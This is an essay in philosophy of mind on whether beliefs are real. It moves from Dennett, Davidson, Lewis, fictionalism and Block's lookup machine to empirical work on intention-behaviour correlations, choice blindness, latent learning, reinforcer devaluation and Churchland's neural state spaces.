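Fodor asked what produces the pattern. Dennett distinguished two empirical claims. The first, which he considered established beyond doubt, is that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behaviour. The second is that a matching pattern inside the brain, with a separate structure for each belief, produces the pattern in behaviour. In 1981 he expected some version of the second claim to prove correct. He reasoned that adding a few more inputs or words to an engineered system tends to multiply its internal complexity many times over, so the brain must have some compact way of avoiding this. Language was the only model anyone had of a system that does. But he insisted that the first claim could be true without the second.

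By 1991 Dennett was defending another explanation of why beliefs look so much like sentences. They do so partly because we put them into words, which are more definite than what they express. He illustrated this with a joke about a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. The customer doesn't want any particular number, but once he names one, he will seem to have wanted exactly that many. To show how a vague process can look precise, Dennett made new frames in which black dots clustered loosely around five points in each row. He then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line and gave them all the colour of the majority. After enough rounds, the smudges became bars with fairly sharp edges, although he had used no rule about bars to make them.

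### Two interpretations of Ella

If a belief is part of a pattern with some noise in it, two people may divide the same behaviour into pattern and noise differently. Dennett imagined that Brown and Jones have each worked out what a third person, Ella, believes and wants, and bet on what she will do. Suppose they each make 100 predictions. Both are right 84 times, both are wrong 4 times, only Brown is right 6 times, and only Jones is right 6 times. Each is right 90% of the time and treats his 10 misses as noise. If those misses have no regularity, neither can improve his account by learning from the other.

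Dennett thought that in such a case there may be no fact about which account gives Ella's real beliefs, even when the matter is serious. In his example, Brown expects her to take her own life and Jones does not. Even if Brown is right, this may be one of his 6 lucky occasions, and no more significant than Jones being right about whether she would order steak or lobster. A neuroscientist might have predicted her suicide, but by studying her brain, not by having a better account of her beliefs.

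Davidson also accepted that more than one interpretation can be right, but he compared this to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, which give different numbers for the same fact. Brown and Jones disagree more seriously, because they expect different things to happen.

Dennett's conclusion is hard to accept about a person's intention to die, and it depends on whether he is right that the brain holds no separate record of each belief. If Fodor is right, there is a further fact about Ella, namely which sentences are in her belief box. Dennett acknowledged this. He claimed that such indeterminacy is possible, but thought radically different interpretations were a negligible worry in practice, because an interpretation has to fit so much behaviour over a human life.

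### Interpretation from scratch

Davidson had come to the same topic through language. According to Gross's *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, he asked what knowledge would let someone understand another person's speech, and what evidence could support that knowledge without taking meaning for granted. He called the task radical interpretation. The interpreter starts with evidence of which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances, and uses it to build a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence of the language is true.

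*One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas) describes a circle in which the interpreter seems to be caught. She can't tell what the speaker means until she knows what he believes, and she can't tell what he believes until she knows what he means. Suppose he says "Es regnet" whenever it rains. He may mean that it is raining, or he may mean that it is snowing and be wrong about the weather every time. Davidson broke the circle with the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent. She can then use these assumptions about his beliefs to work out what he means. *Charity Goes Deep* (Avramides, 2025) stresses that for Davidson this principle is not optional. An interpreter who dropped it would have no reason to treat the sounds as speech at all.

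Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter much more information. She knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, over his body's whole history and down to the charge of each particle in it, but nothing about his mind. She has to work out what he believes and wants, and what his words mean. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts about a person fix the mental ones, and he listed six principles that connect them. He was not proposing a method for finding out what anyone thinks.

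| Principle | What a correct interpretation of Karl must do |
|---|---|
| Charity | Give him roughly the beliefs and desires that we would have had with his evidence and training |
| Rationalization | Give him beliefs and desires that provide good reasons for the way his body moves |
| Truthfulness | Fit his speech to a custom among speakers of trying to say what is true |
| Generativity | Derive the meanings of his sentences from a finite and fairly simple set of rules |
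| Manifestation | Make what he is ready to say match what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive |
| Triangle | Give him the same beliefs whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Assuming that someone is rational is not enough to work out what he believes from what he does. Suppose Karl takes an umbrella, which reduces his comfort by 2 units, while getting wet would reduce it by 10. If his credence in rain (his degree of belief, as a probability between 0 and 1) is *p*, his expected loss from leaving the umbrella behind is 10*p*. Taking it is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.2, and an interpreter could explain his choice by a credence of 0.5. But she could also give him a credence of only 0.1 and suppose that getting wet would reduce his comfort by 30 units. His expected loss without the umbrella would then be 3, which is still more than the 2 he loses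 by carrying it. Charity favours the first interpretation if Karl has just heard a forecast of a 50% chance of rain and people with his upbringing don't usually mind rain so much.

Lewis thought Davidson had relied too heavily on speech. He preferred to work out a person's attitudes first, from everything the person does, including speaking, and only then work out what their words mean. This order has the advantage of letting us attribute attitudes to creatures that don't speak.

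Lewis also allowed less indeterminacy. He accepted that no interpretation will fit all six principles perfectly, and that several compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to accept that two different sets of beliefs could both fit perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the principles. Brown and Jones's disagreement is consistent with his view, because each of them gets Ella wrong a tenth of the time, and Lewis allowed that imperfect interpretations could differ.

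Lewis admitted in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) that he had posed the problem as if Karl were the only one of his kind. The correction matters for anyone whose behaviour is a poor guide to his mind. If a stroke leaves a man unable to move or speak, almost nothing he does supports one interpretation over another. But his brain may be in the same states that accompany certain beliefs in other people, which would be a good reason to ascribe those beliefs to him.

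All three philosophers make rationality part of what it is to have beliefs. Dennett started by assuming perfect rationality and revised downward as the evidence required. He thought the assumption works because natural selection has tended to produce creatures that believe and want what they should. This is at best roughly true, since a false belief sometimes helps an animal survive. The assumption also fails when people deceive themselves or seem to believe two contradictory things. Dennett held that in those cases there is often no fact about exactly what the person believes. A realist such as Fodor would say that there is a fact, but that this method of interpretation can't discover it.

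### Belief as a useful fiction

Mental fictionalists go further than Dennett. They hold that belief reports are not literally true, but that we are right to go on making them. Kendall Walton pointed out that we can tell someone where the town of Crotone is by saying it is on the arch of the Italian boot, even though Italy isn't a boot. Adam Toon argues in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023) that talk of the mind works the same way. We talk as if people had inside them something like the spoken sentences, lists and pictures we are familiar with. Ann has no inner note that says "rain", but describing her as if she did is a good way to convey how she will behave. Tamás Demeter, another fictionalist, also denies that such talk states facts about inner states, and sees it as a way of making sense of what people do.

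Critics object that pretending is itself a mental act. To pretend that a tree stump is a bear, a child seems to need an intention to pretend and some idea of a bear. If there are no such states, nobody can pretend that there are, and the theory is self-defeating. The philosopher Richard Joyce discussed this threat in 2013 as "fictionalist suicide".

Fictionalists can reply that pretence doesn't have to be an inner state. We might describe it as a practice, as when children treat a stump as a bear by running from it, growling on its behalf and correcting anyone who sits on it. Sellars's imaginary ancestors could have played such a game before they had words for thoughts. The reply is promising, but fictionalists still have to explain the difference between a child who is pretending that the stump is a bear and one who mistakes it for a bear, since both will run from it, just as eliminativists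 have to explain assertion.

Fictionalism may also differ less from Dennett's view than it appears. Just as the remark about the boot is apt because of Italy's real shape, "Ann believes it will rain" is apt because of a real pattern in what she does and would do. Dennett says that this pattern makes the report true, while fictionalists say that it makes the report useful. On either view, it is correct to make the same reports, and we learn the same things from them about how Ann will behave.

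### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known counterexample to views that tie the mind to behaviour alone. Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour and store them in a machine. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the person answers, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with those three lines, and so on. The machine would talk as sensibly as a person for the hour, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

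Block used his machine to argue against a definition of intelligence, but it is also a problem for interpretationism, the view that having a belief consists in behaving in ways that others can predict well or make sense of by attributing that belief to you. We could predict the machine's replies very well by treating it as someone who knows about the weather and likes to talk about opera. By Dennett's definition, it would then have beliefs about the weather, but most people feel that it merely repeats what its programmers believed.

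No one could build this machine. If a person had only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each of 20 turns, the programmers would have to prepare for 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, sequences of remarks, which is more than the number of atoms in the Sun. Any real machine that talked so well for so long would therefore have to produce its answers without preparing for every sequence. This makes the intentional stance a reliable guide to which real things have beliefs. But Dennett said that being predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer, and Block needs only a possible case to refute that definition.

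Dennett's defenders could use his own account of patterns to amend the definition, requiring that a believer produce its behaviour from something much more compact than a list of that behaviour. This would exclude Block's machine, because its table stores every answer separately, without compression, like the list that gives the colour of all 900 dots. The amendment seems right, but accepting it means giving up the claim that behaviour is all that matters.

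Lewis's earlier definition of belief gave him a stronger defence, because it requires inner states that are caused by perception and combine with different desires to produce behaviour. An entry in the table only makes the machine print one line at one point in one conversation. Nothing in the machine corresponds to Maria's belief that the shop shuts at five, which can lead her to go out early if she wants milk or stay at home if she wants to avoid the shopkeeper.

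### Can an instrument cause anything?

Horgan and Woodward insisted that Ann's belief helps to cause her to take the umbrella. If beliefs are like centres of gravity, it is hard to see how they could, since a mathematical point can't push anything. The difficulty is worse for fictionalists, because fictional things don't exist and so can't cause anything. De Brigard, who treats mental terms as shortcuts for organising what we observe, accepts that folk psychology could be vindicated even if people turned out to be zombies with no inner life. His view protects folk psychology from any discovery about the brain, but it also means that we can explain why Ann took the umbrella without identifying a cause inside her.

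Dennett denied that his view makes beliefs powerless. He gave the example of a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more of the people who saw it in New York would come to believe they could eat for nothing. The size of the crowd depends heavily on the sign's meaning and little on its typeface or colour. Dennett took causal power to be this kind of testable relationship, in which varying one thing varies another. He thought that philosophers who wanted more had taken their idea of causation from a few examples in physics and chemistry.

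This account of causation is reasonable, and scientists rely on something like it whenever they run a controlled trial. But the experimenter here directly varies only the sign. To conclude that belief makes the difference, we have to suppose that reading the sign changes something in people, which then affects where they go. A realist will say that this something is the belief. Dennett could agree, as long as the realist doesn't also require the belief to be a single separable part of the brain.

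Ella is a harder case for Dennett. Suppose she stays home from a party. Brown says she stayed because she believed her sister would be there, and Jones says she stayed because she believed it would be dull. Suppose also that both accounts predict her equally well over the years. Dennett would have to say either that both beliefs caused her to stay, although each interpreter denies that she had the belief the other attributes to her, or that there is no fact about which belief did. Davidson could say that some event in her brain caused her to stay, however we describe it. But the interpreters already agree on that and want to know which belief it was.

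## How well beliefs and intentions predict what people do

Fodor, Churchland and Dennett all assumed that ordinary people predict one another well, but none of them gave a figure. Psychologists have measured something similar, which is how well people's intentions predict their own behaviour. Most of this work is on health, and it finds that people who intend to exercise or eat better often don't.

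### Turning beliefs into scores

Many of these studies use the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed from earlier work with Martin Fishbein. *Progress on theory of planned behavior research* (Hagger and Hamilton, 2025) describes its main claims. People form an intention from their attitude to an act (how good or bad they think it would be), the subjective norm (whether they think people who matter to them would approve) and perceived behavioural control (how able they think they are to do it). The intention then leads to the act. "Attitude" here means an evaluation, not a propositional attitude.

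Suppose a psychologist wants to predict whether Maria will go running three times next week. She first asks similar people what they think running would do for them, and turns the common answers into questions. Maria rates how likely running is to improve her sleep, from 1 to 7, and how good or bad better sleep would be, from −3 to +3. If she answers 6 and +3, the psychologist multiplies them to get 18. Maria also rates the chance that running will use up her evenings at 5, and losing them at −2, which subtracts 10 and leaves a score of 8. The first rating in each pair measures a belief and the second a want, so the total is a numerical version of the folk rule that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want.

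Similar questions give scores for the norm and for control. Finally, Maria rates how strongly she agrees with "I intend to go running three times next week", and a week later the psychologist finds out how often she ran. Ajzen insisted that the questions match the behaviour closely, including its place and time. Asking Maria whether she likes exercise would predict her runs poorly.

### How much the scores predict

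Researchers usually report the result as a share of variance explained. Variance measures how much people differ. Intention would explain 100% of the variance in running if it let us predict exactly how often each person runs, and none if it didn't help us predict this at all. With a single predictor, the share is the square of the correlation.

McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour across many kinds of behaviour, which means that intention accounts for 28% of the variance in behaviour. For physical activity, *Beyond the cross-section* (2025) puts the share at 23% to 28%. Some meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, add perceived control as a second predictor, and *Promoting physical activity through text messages* reports that the two together account for 19% to 36%. A more recent meta-analysis, *Inconsistency between words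 and deeds* (2025), found a weaker link between intending to exercise and exercising. It pooled 109 estimates from 47,548 people and found a correlation of 0.41, or 17% of the variance. The estimates varied widely between studies.

If intention and behaviour scores both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.53 means that someone with above-average intention has about a 68% chance of above-average behaviour, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.41, the figure is about 64%. The shares of 28% and 17% are therefore not the percentages of predictions from intention that come true.

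Intentions predict behaviour better under the conditions most of us would expect. Hagger and Hamilton report that the link between intention and behaviour is stronger when less time separates them. In 39 tests covering ten health behaviours, it was also stronger among people who thought they had more control. This supports Fodor's defence of rules that hold only "other things being equal", because researchers named some of those other things in advance and measured their effect. Their predictions could have failed, and one did. Ajzen had predicted that control would also strengthen the influence of attitudes and norms on intentions, but the same research found little sign of this.

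### Changing an intention

A correlation doesn't show that intentions cause behaviour. Someone who ran all last year will probably intend to run next week and do so, even if the intention contributes nothing. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a control group. The treatments changed intentions by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). If the scores follow bell curves, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group and did more of the behaviour than about 64%.

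Experiments that strengthened people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed their behaviour by 0.36 standard deviations. This roughly agrees with correlational studies, which found a correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour. If that correlation were entirely due to intentions causing behaviour, the expected change would be 0.53 × 0.66, or 0.35 standard deviations. Psychologists nonetheless often cite the experimental result as evidence of a gap between intending and acting, and *The Intention-Behavior Gap* contrasts it with how well intentions predict behaviour in correlational studies.

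This is only a rough check, because the treatments may have changed behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching people a skill. McDermott also contrasts Webb and Sheeran's result with a 2012 meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau, which found a weaker effect on exercise. Even so, a good part of the correlation is probably causal, as a realist would expect. An eliminativist could accept this but say that the inner state the treatments changed, which people report as an intention, is nothing like what folk psychology describes.

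### Four identical pairs of stockings

Intention scores depend on how accurately people report on themselves. We also ask people why they acted, and usually accept their answers. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that such answers are often guesses.

In a well-known study, researchers set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position had mattered. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers (here, the brand Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned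 the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour using general ideas about what causes what, much as an outsider would. This is close to Churchland's view that introspection is a habit of applying a theory to oneself. Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own guesses about what would influence people were no better. They also acknowledged that the shoppers might have denied that position influenced them to avoid looking silly.

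Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, revived a 1978 objection that the shoppers may have been right about their reasons. People looked at the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. Suppose a shopper's rule was to prefer each new pair unless it was worse than the one before. Because the pairs were identical, she would end up with the last one. She would have chosen by comparing quality, as she said, and position would have mattered only because it set the order in which she looked.

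We can correctly explain the shopper's choice by saying that she wanted the best pair and believed, wrongly, that this was it. But she didn't know how she had come to believe it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptics have confused introspecting a decision with knowing what caused it.

More recent experiments have found much better self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. The options differed in nine features, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. Participants then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. On average, the stated and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 in a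 study of films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the homes.

Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to another person, who could earn money by working out the weights. These observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices, so participants weren't relying only on general ideas an outsider would share. Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the weights, with 35% to 47% getting the method fully right, compared with about 17% by guessing. The conditions favoured accuracy, because participants had a list of the possible reasons and knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose.

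### Defending a choice one didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure was no more than 26% even when the researchers included swaps that people mentioned afterwards.

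Most participants then gave reasons, as confidently and in as much detail as for their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while looking at a solemn face. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* later reported that 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces. When Hall (2010) repeated the trick with tastes and smells, people detected no more than a third of the swaps.

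Perhaps many people notice the swap but say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this with a computer version of the task. They measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and afterwards asked participants to pick out the swapped choices. Pupils widened after a swap even when participants hadn't mentioned the swap. In an experiment with colour photographs, people later picked out 115 of the 138 swaps they hadn't mentioned at the time. Some had thought they pressed the wrong key, and others had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

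With black-and-white faces, which were closer to the original pictures, people picked out only 20 of 68 swaps. They may have noticed more and forgotten them, since their pupils had widened even at swaps they couldn't pick out later. The results may not carry over fully to the card trick, where nobody could blame a computer error. People's silence about swaps they noticed probably accounts for a good deal of choice blindness, but it is not clear how much of the original result it explains.

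Most of us would have predicted that someone handed the wrong photograph would object, but about three times in four they didn't. This is a failure of folk psychology, but if Grassi and colleagues are right, we can explain much of it by ascribing further beliefs, such as a participant's belief that they pressed the wrong key. The choices were also unimportant, whereas in a study that Grassi and colleagues cite, children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of the swaps.

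### Why the figures can be too low or too high

A share of variance can be small even when intentions are an excellent guide to behaviour. Suppose 100 employees say whether they intend to come to work tomorrow:

| | Comes to work | Stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to come | 95 | 2 |
| Doesn't intend to come | 2 | 1 |

Predictions based on intention would be right for 96 of the 100 people, yet intention explains only about 10% of the variance because their behaviour varies so little. There is little reason to study whether people who intend to go home after work do so. Psychologists learn more from behaviours on which people differ, such as exercise and dieting, but these are often hard to keep up.

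We would do even better at predicting who comes to work by assuming that all 100 employees will, which would be right 97 times without asking anyone. But if a friend has agreed to meet us outside the station at noon on Saturday, a general rule about where people spend their Saturdays wouldn't tell us where she will be. We can predict it from what she agreed to, and she is usually there. Successes like this are too ordinary for anyone to have counted them, so the published figures probably understate how well we predict one another.

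The figures can also overstate the influence of beliefs and intentions, because habit and situation often predict the same act. A commuter intends to catch the 8.15 train and catches it, but anyone who had watched her for a month could have predicted this without knowing her intention. Hagger and Hamilton describe a meta-analysis in which habit and intention each helped to predict health behaviours, with habit having larger effects on simple behaviours and on those likely to become habitual. A study that measures only intention may therefore overstate its effect by including some of the effect of habit. Situations raise the same problem, since nearly everyone at a funeral is quiet, whatever they thought of the person who died.

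This doubt also applies to our successful everyday predictions, many of which we could have made from routine alone. New arrangements are better evidence for folk psychology. When Fodor agreed to fly to Arizona, his host could not have used Fodor's habits to predict that he would come. A fair test would take a random sample of the predictions people make in a day, count how many come true, and compare their accuracy with that of predictions based only on habit and situation. None of these studies does that, so the overall accuracy of folk psychology is still unknown.

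### The premises of success and failure

Fodor's argument needs folk psychology to predict behaviour so often that its truth is the best explanation of its success. The measured results are weaker than that. Intentions probably affect behaviour, but they leave most of the differences between people unexplained for the behaviours psychologists have studied most. Fodor could answer that a questionnaire records an intention only once, and intentions change. On Monday Maria may intend to run, but by Friday she may prefer to stay in bed. Someone who knew she had changed her mind would have predicted her behaviour correctly. This defence is reasonable, but it means his premise rests mainly on successes that nobody has counted.

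Dennett's claim requires less accurate prediction, because a real pattern can contain a lot of noise. It is weakened only if habit and situation predict what people do so well that ascribing beliefs adds nothing. The finding that intention predicts behaviour alongside habit is evidence against this.

Churchland granted that we predict one another well, so modest correlations add little to his case. He objected that folk psychology explains too little and has stopped improving. The second objection is hard to defend, since psychologists have put folk psychology's central rule in numerical form, tested it and corrected parts of it. But one of their main corrections was to add habit, which is neither a belief nor a want. If they have to keep adding such things, folk psychology may end up as only one part of a larger theory of behaviour.

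## Theories of behaviour that do without belief

Churchland could only sketch the successors to folk psychology, but scientists before and after him worked out theories of behaviour that avoid the word "belief". Such a theory may replace only the word and still include beliefs, as with "schmelief". To replace the role of belief as well, it has to predict what people do without separating what they take to be true from what they want.

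### Behaviour without an inside

The most thorough attempt to explain behaviour without belief was behaviourism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its fullest form holds that psychology is the science of behaviour, not of the mind, and that the sources of behaviour are in the environment.

Skinner explained an animal's behaviour by the consequences of its past actions. If a hungry pigeon pecks a lit key and grain arrives, it will peck more often when the key is lit, and the grain is then called a reinforcer. On this account, Ann takes an umbrella under a grey sky because umbrellas have kept her dry on such days before. Skinner held in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) that when we say someone's beliefs have changed, only her likelihood of acting in certain ways has changed.

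He also raised a good objection to explaining behaviour by belief. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) he argued that inner mental causes look fictional because we so easily find them to have "just the properties needed to account for the behavior". If Ann takes her umbrella, we say she believed it would rain, and if she leaves it, we say she didn't.

Behaviourists had real successes. If a pigeon gets grain for its first peck after each minute has passed, it pauses after eating and pecks faster as the minute runs out. Animals that got food for only some responses, unpredictably, keep responding longer after the food stops than animals that got it for every response. Skinner and his colleagues found such patterns in several species, and nobody had derived them from folk psychology.

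In 1957 Skinner extended his method to speech. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959) that Skinner's terms have a clear meaning in the laboratory but lose it when applied to conversation. In the laboratory the experimenter knows what the stimulus is because she produces it, for example by switching on a light. Someone looking at a painting may say "Dutch", or that it clashes with the wallpaper, or that it is hanging too low. Skinner could say that a different property of the painting controlled each remark, but he could identify the property only after hearing the remark. Skinner also held that the person or thing a name stands for controls the use of the name. Chomsky answered that he had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without being stimulated by the man or the city.

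Reinforcement had the same problem. A man who hears "Your money or your life" will usually hand over his wallet, but he can't have learned to do so by being killed for refusing. Chomsky thought that once Skinner had stretched "reinforced by" to cover every such case, it meant little more than mental terms like "wants" or "likes", and was less precise than they were.

The behaviourist Kenneth MacCorquodale answered in 1970 that Skinner had offered an untested hypothesis about speech. That is true, but nobody can test the hypothesis without some way of identifying the stimulus before the person speaks. Chomsky's objection does not affect Skinner's results with pigeons. Other psychologists challenged behaviourism with experiments on animals.

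### Learning a maze for nothing

In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran rats once a day through a maze with fourteen choice points. One group always found food at the end, a second never did, and a third found none until day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on day 12 the third group did as well as the rats that had found food every day.

If food strengthens whatever the rat has just done, one meal should have improved the third group only slightly. The rats that always got food had taken many days to reach the same standard. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the third group had learned the layout during the ten days without food, but didn't use what it had learned until it had a reason to.

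A behaviourist can answer that something other than food was rewarding these rats, such as being taken out of the maze. This would fit the unfed rats' slight improvement over the first ten days. The sudden overnight change is harder to explain this way, because the rats were taken out of the maze every day.

Tolman called what the rats had acquired an expectation, and later a "cognitive map". Scholars dispute whether this brought belief back. *Ambivalent Tolman* (2026) argues that he was trying to repair behaviourism from within, and that reading "purpose" and "expectation" in his early work as a modern cognitive psychologist would is anachronistic, though his ambiguous prose invited it. Whatever he meant, the state he posited had part of the role of belief, because it came from experience and made little difference to what the rats did until they had a reward to run for.

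### When the food turns bad

The maze experiment doesn't show whether the rats ran to get the food or turned left and right only because the presence of food excited them. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to distinguish an act that an animal performs for its result from one that past rewards have made habitual.

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind, which came whatever they did.
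2. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned, and a control group an aversion to the free food. The usual way to do this, as *Place vs. Response Learning* (2021) explains, is to follow the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill.
3. The rats could then press the lever again, but no food of either kind arrived. The experimenters counted the presses.

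The rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less in two experiments. In one, the rats received the two foods on separate days, and in the other, the foods alternated within each session.

Withholding the food in the third step was essential. If the food had arrived, the rats could have learned during that step that pressing now led to something nasty. Because it was withheld, nothing bad had ever followed a press. The control group showed that the drop in pressing didn't come from illness or from disliking just any food, and later tests confirmed that the two groups had aversions of about the same strength.

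Suppose a rat stores only a running score of how rewarding pressing has been, and the score is 10. The illness lowers the value of the food from 10 to −5 but leaves the score for pressing unchanged. The rat should keep pressing until a press has led it to taste the food and lower the score. If the rat instead stores both that pressing produces this food and how good the food is, it can combine the two and stop at once, as the rats seem to have done.

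The result matters because associative theories have become much more powerful since Skinner. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) built a model on Skinner's idea of chaining, in which an animal learns a sequence of acts because each step becomes rewarding in itself. The model can learn the best behaviour in a wide range of natural situations. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018) used a model of this kind to simulate two well-known studies of planning, one with orangutans and bonobos and another with ravens, and reproduced the main patterns in both. So an ape that picks up a tool it will need later may not be thinking about the future. But a model that attaches values only to situations and acts will fail to reproduce the result of the devaluation experiment, for the same reason as the rat with a single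 score.

### Tests that belief can fail

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used such experiments to answer Skinner's complaint. They proposed that we may explain an animal's act by belief and desire only if the act passes two tests. The desire criterion is that the act changes when how much the animal wants the outcome changes, which devaluation checks. The belief criterion is that the act depends on whether it really brings about the outcome. A rat might approach a lever only because the lever has become a signal for food, without grasping what pressing it does.

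One way to check the belief criterion is to reverse the arrangement so that the act cancels the food. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned that a small light meant food, and pecked at the light. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. The light therefore stopped signalling food, and the bird stopped pecking. Food then followed the light again, so the bird resumed pecking and lost the food again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and such cycles can go on indefinitely.

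Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had objected that an animal might reasonably keep believing that approaching food works if it sometimes still gets the food, as chicks did on about 30% of trials in a similar experiment. That defence is harder to apply to the pigeon, whose pecking came back because food had arrived when it didn't peck. If the pigeon believed that pecking brings food, we would expect the opposite.

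Rats' lever pressing does better. Dickinson and other colleagues found in 1996 that its consequences control it directly.

Heyes and Dickinson stress that failing a test doesn't prove that belief is absent. Rats that have worked for sugar water when hungry change how hard they work for it when thirsty only if they have had a chance to drink it while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might expect a change, see none, and wrongly conclude that the rats' wants had no effect on their behaviour.

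I think these tests are the best reply to Skinner, since they make explanation by belief riskier than he thought it could be. They show that a state plays the role of a belief in behaviour, but not that it has every feature people have meant by "belief". Davidson argued that a creature can't have a belief without the concept of belief, which he thought requires language, and lever experiments don't test that claim. Passing the tests also doesn't show that a rat's state has a content as fine-grained as Ann's belief about Mark Twain.

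### Acts that fail

In 1982 Adams reported that rats which had earned several hundred food rewards by pressing a lever kept pressing it after the food had become unpleasant. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit. *Actions and Habits*, a chapter published in 2018, describes two systems that run at the same time and whose effects on behaviour add together. One combines a belief that the act causes the outcome with a desire for the outcome. In the other, the surroundings trigger the response, either directly or through an expectation of the reward.

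Researchers still use the test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), the experimenters gave mice 45 minutes to drink their fill of one of two flavours of a nutritional drink. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour that pressing earned than after drinking the other.

The same procedure has given much weaker results with people. A 2009 study found that people who had practised for three days kept pressing a key for a food they had just eaten their fill of, while people who had practised for one day pressed less. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits through long practice, two of them using the same task. Other teams also found that the amount of practice made no difference. They suggested that many people form habits within a day, since most of their participants kept pressing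 for the unwanted food however long they had practised.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the food, perhaps because they hoped to eat it later or thought that earning more would count as doing well. The researchers therefore replaced food with money and made one of two outcomes cost participants money instead of earning it. Among 107 students, the length of training again had no effect, but this time most responded as if they were pursuing a goal. Apparent habits were more common among those for whom the devaluation had worked less well and those who had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers found the same link with devaluation when they reanalysed data from two of the earlier studies.

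We can go wrong by crediting people with too little thought as well as with too much. A participant who presses for food when full seems to be acting out of habit until we learn that she meant to take the food home. People do show habits in the laboratory when they have to respond very fast, but the same people act on their goals when they have more time. Some behaviour is controlled without belief, but at least in these tasks it is far less than the early studies suggested.

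### Thought as a path through a space

Churchland's own candidate came from neuroscience. Suppose three neurons fire at 20, 50 and 10 impulses a second. We can describe their joint activity as the point (20, 50, 10) in a three-dimensional space, and the activity of a billion neurons as a point in a space with a billion dimensions. As the firing rates change, the point moves. During the 1980s Churchland proposed that thinking is this kind of movement, and that learning changes the paths the point takes by altering the connections between neurons. Nothing in this account resembles a sentence or a logical inference.

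He drew a prediction from it in 2005. On a standard theory of colour vision, every colour we see is a point in a three-dimensional space, and tiring some of the cells involved should push activity to points that no light from a surface could produce. If we stare at a bright yellow patch and then look at something black, we should see a blue that is as dark as black but still plainly blue. Many people who try it say they do. Folk psychology has produced no comparable prediction, though this success concerns sensations rather than beliefs.

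In a 2013 study closer to belief, Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and colleagues showed monkeys a cloud of coloured, moving dots, with a cue indicating whether to respond to the colour or the movement. Recordings from the front of the brain suggested that information about both colour and movement arrived there on every trial. The cue changed which of the two pushed brain activity towards a choice.

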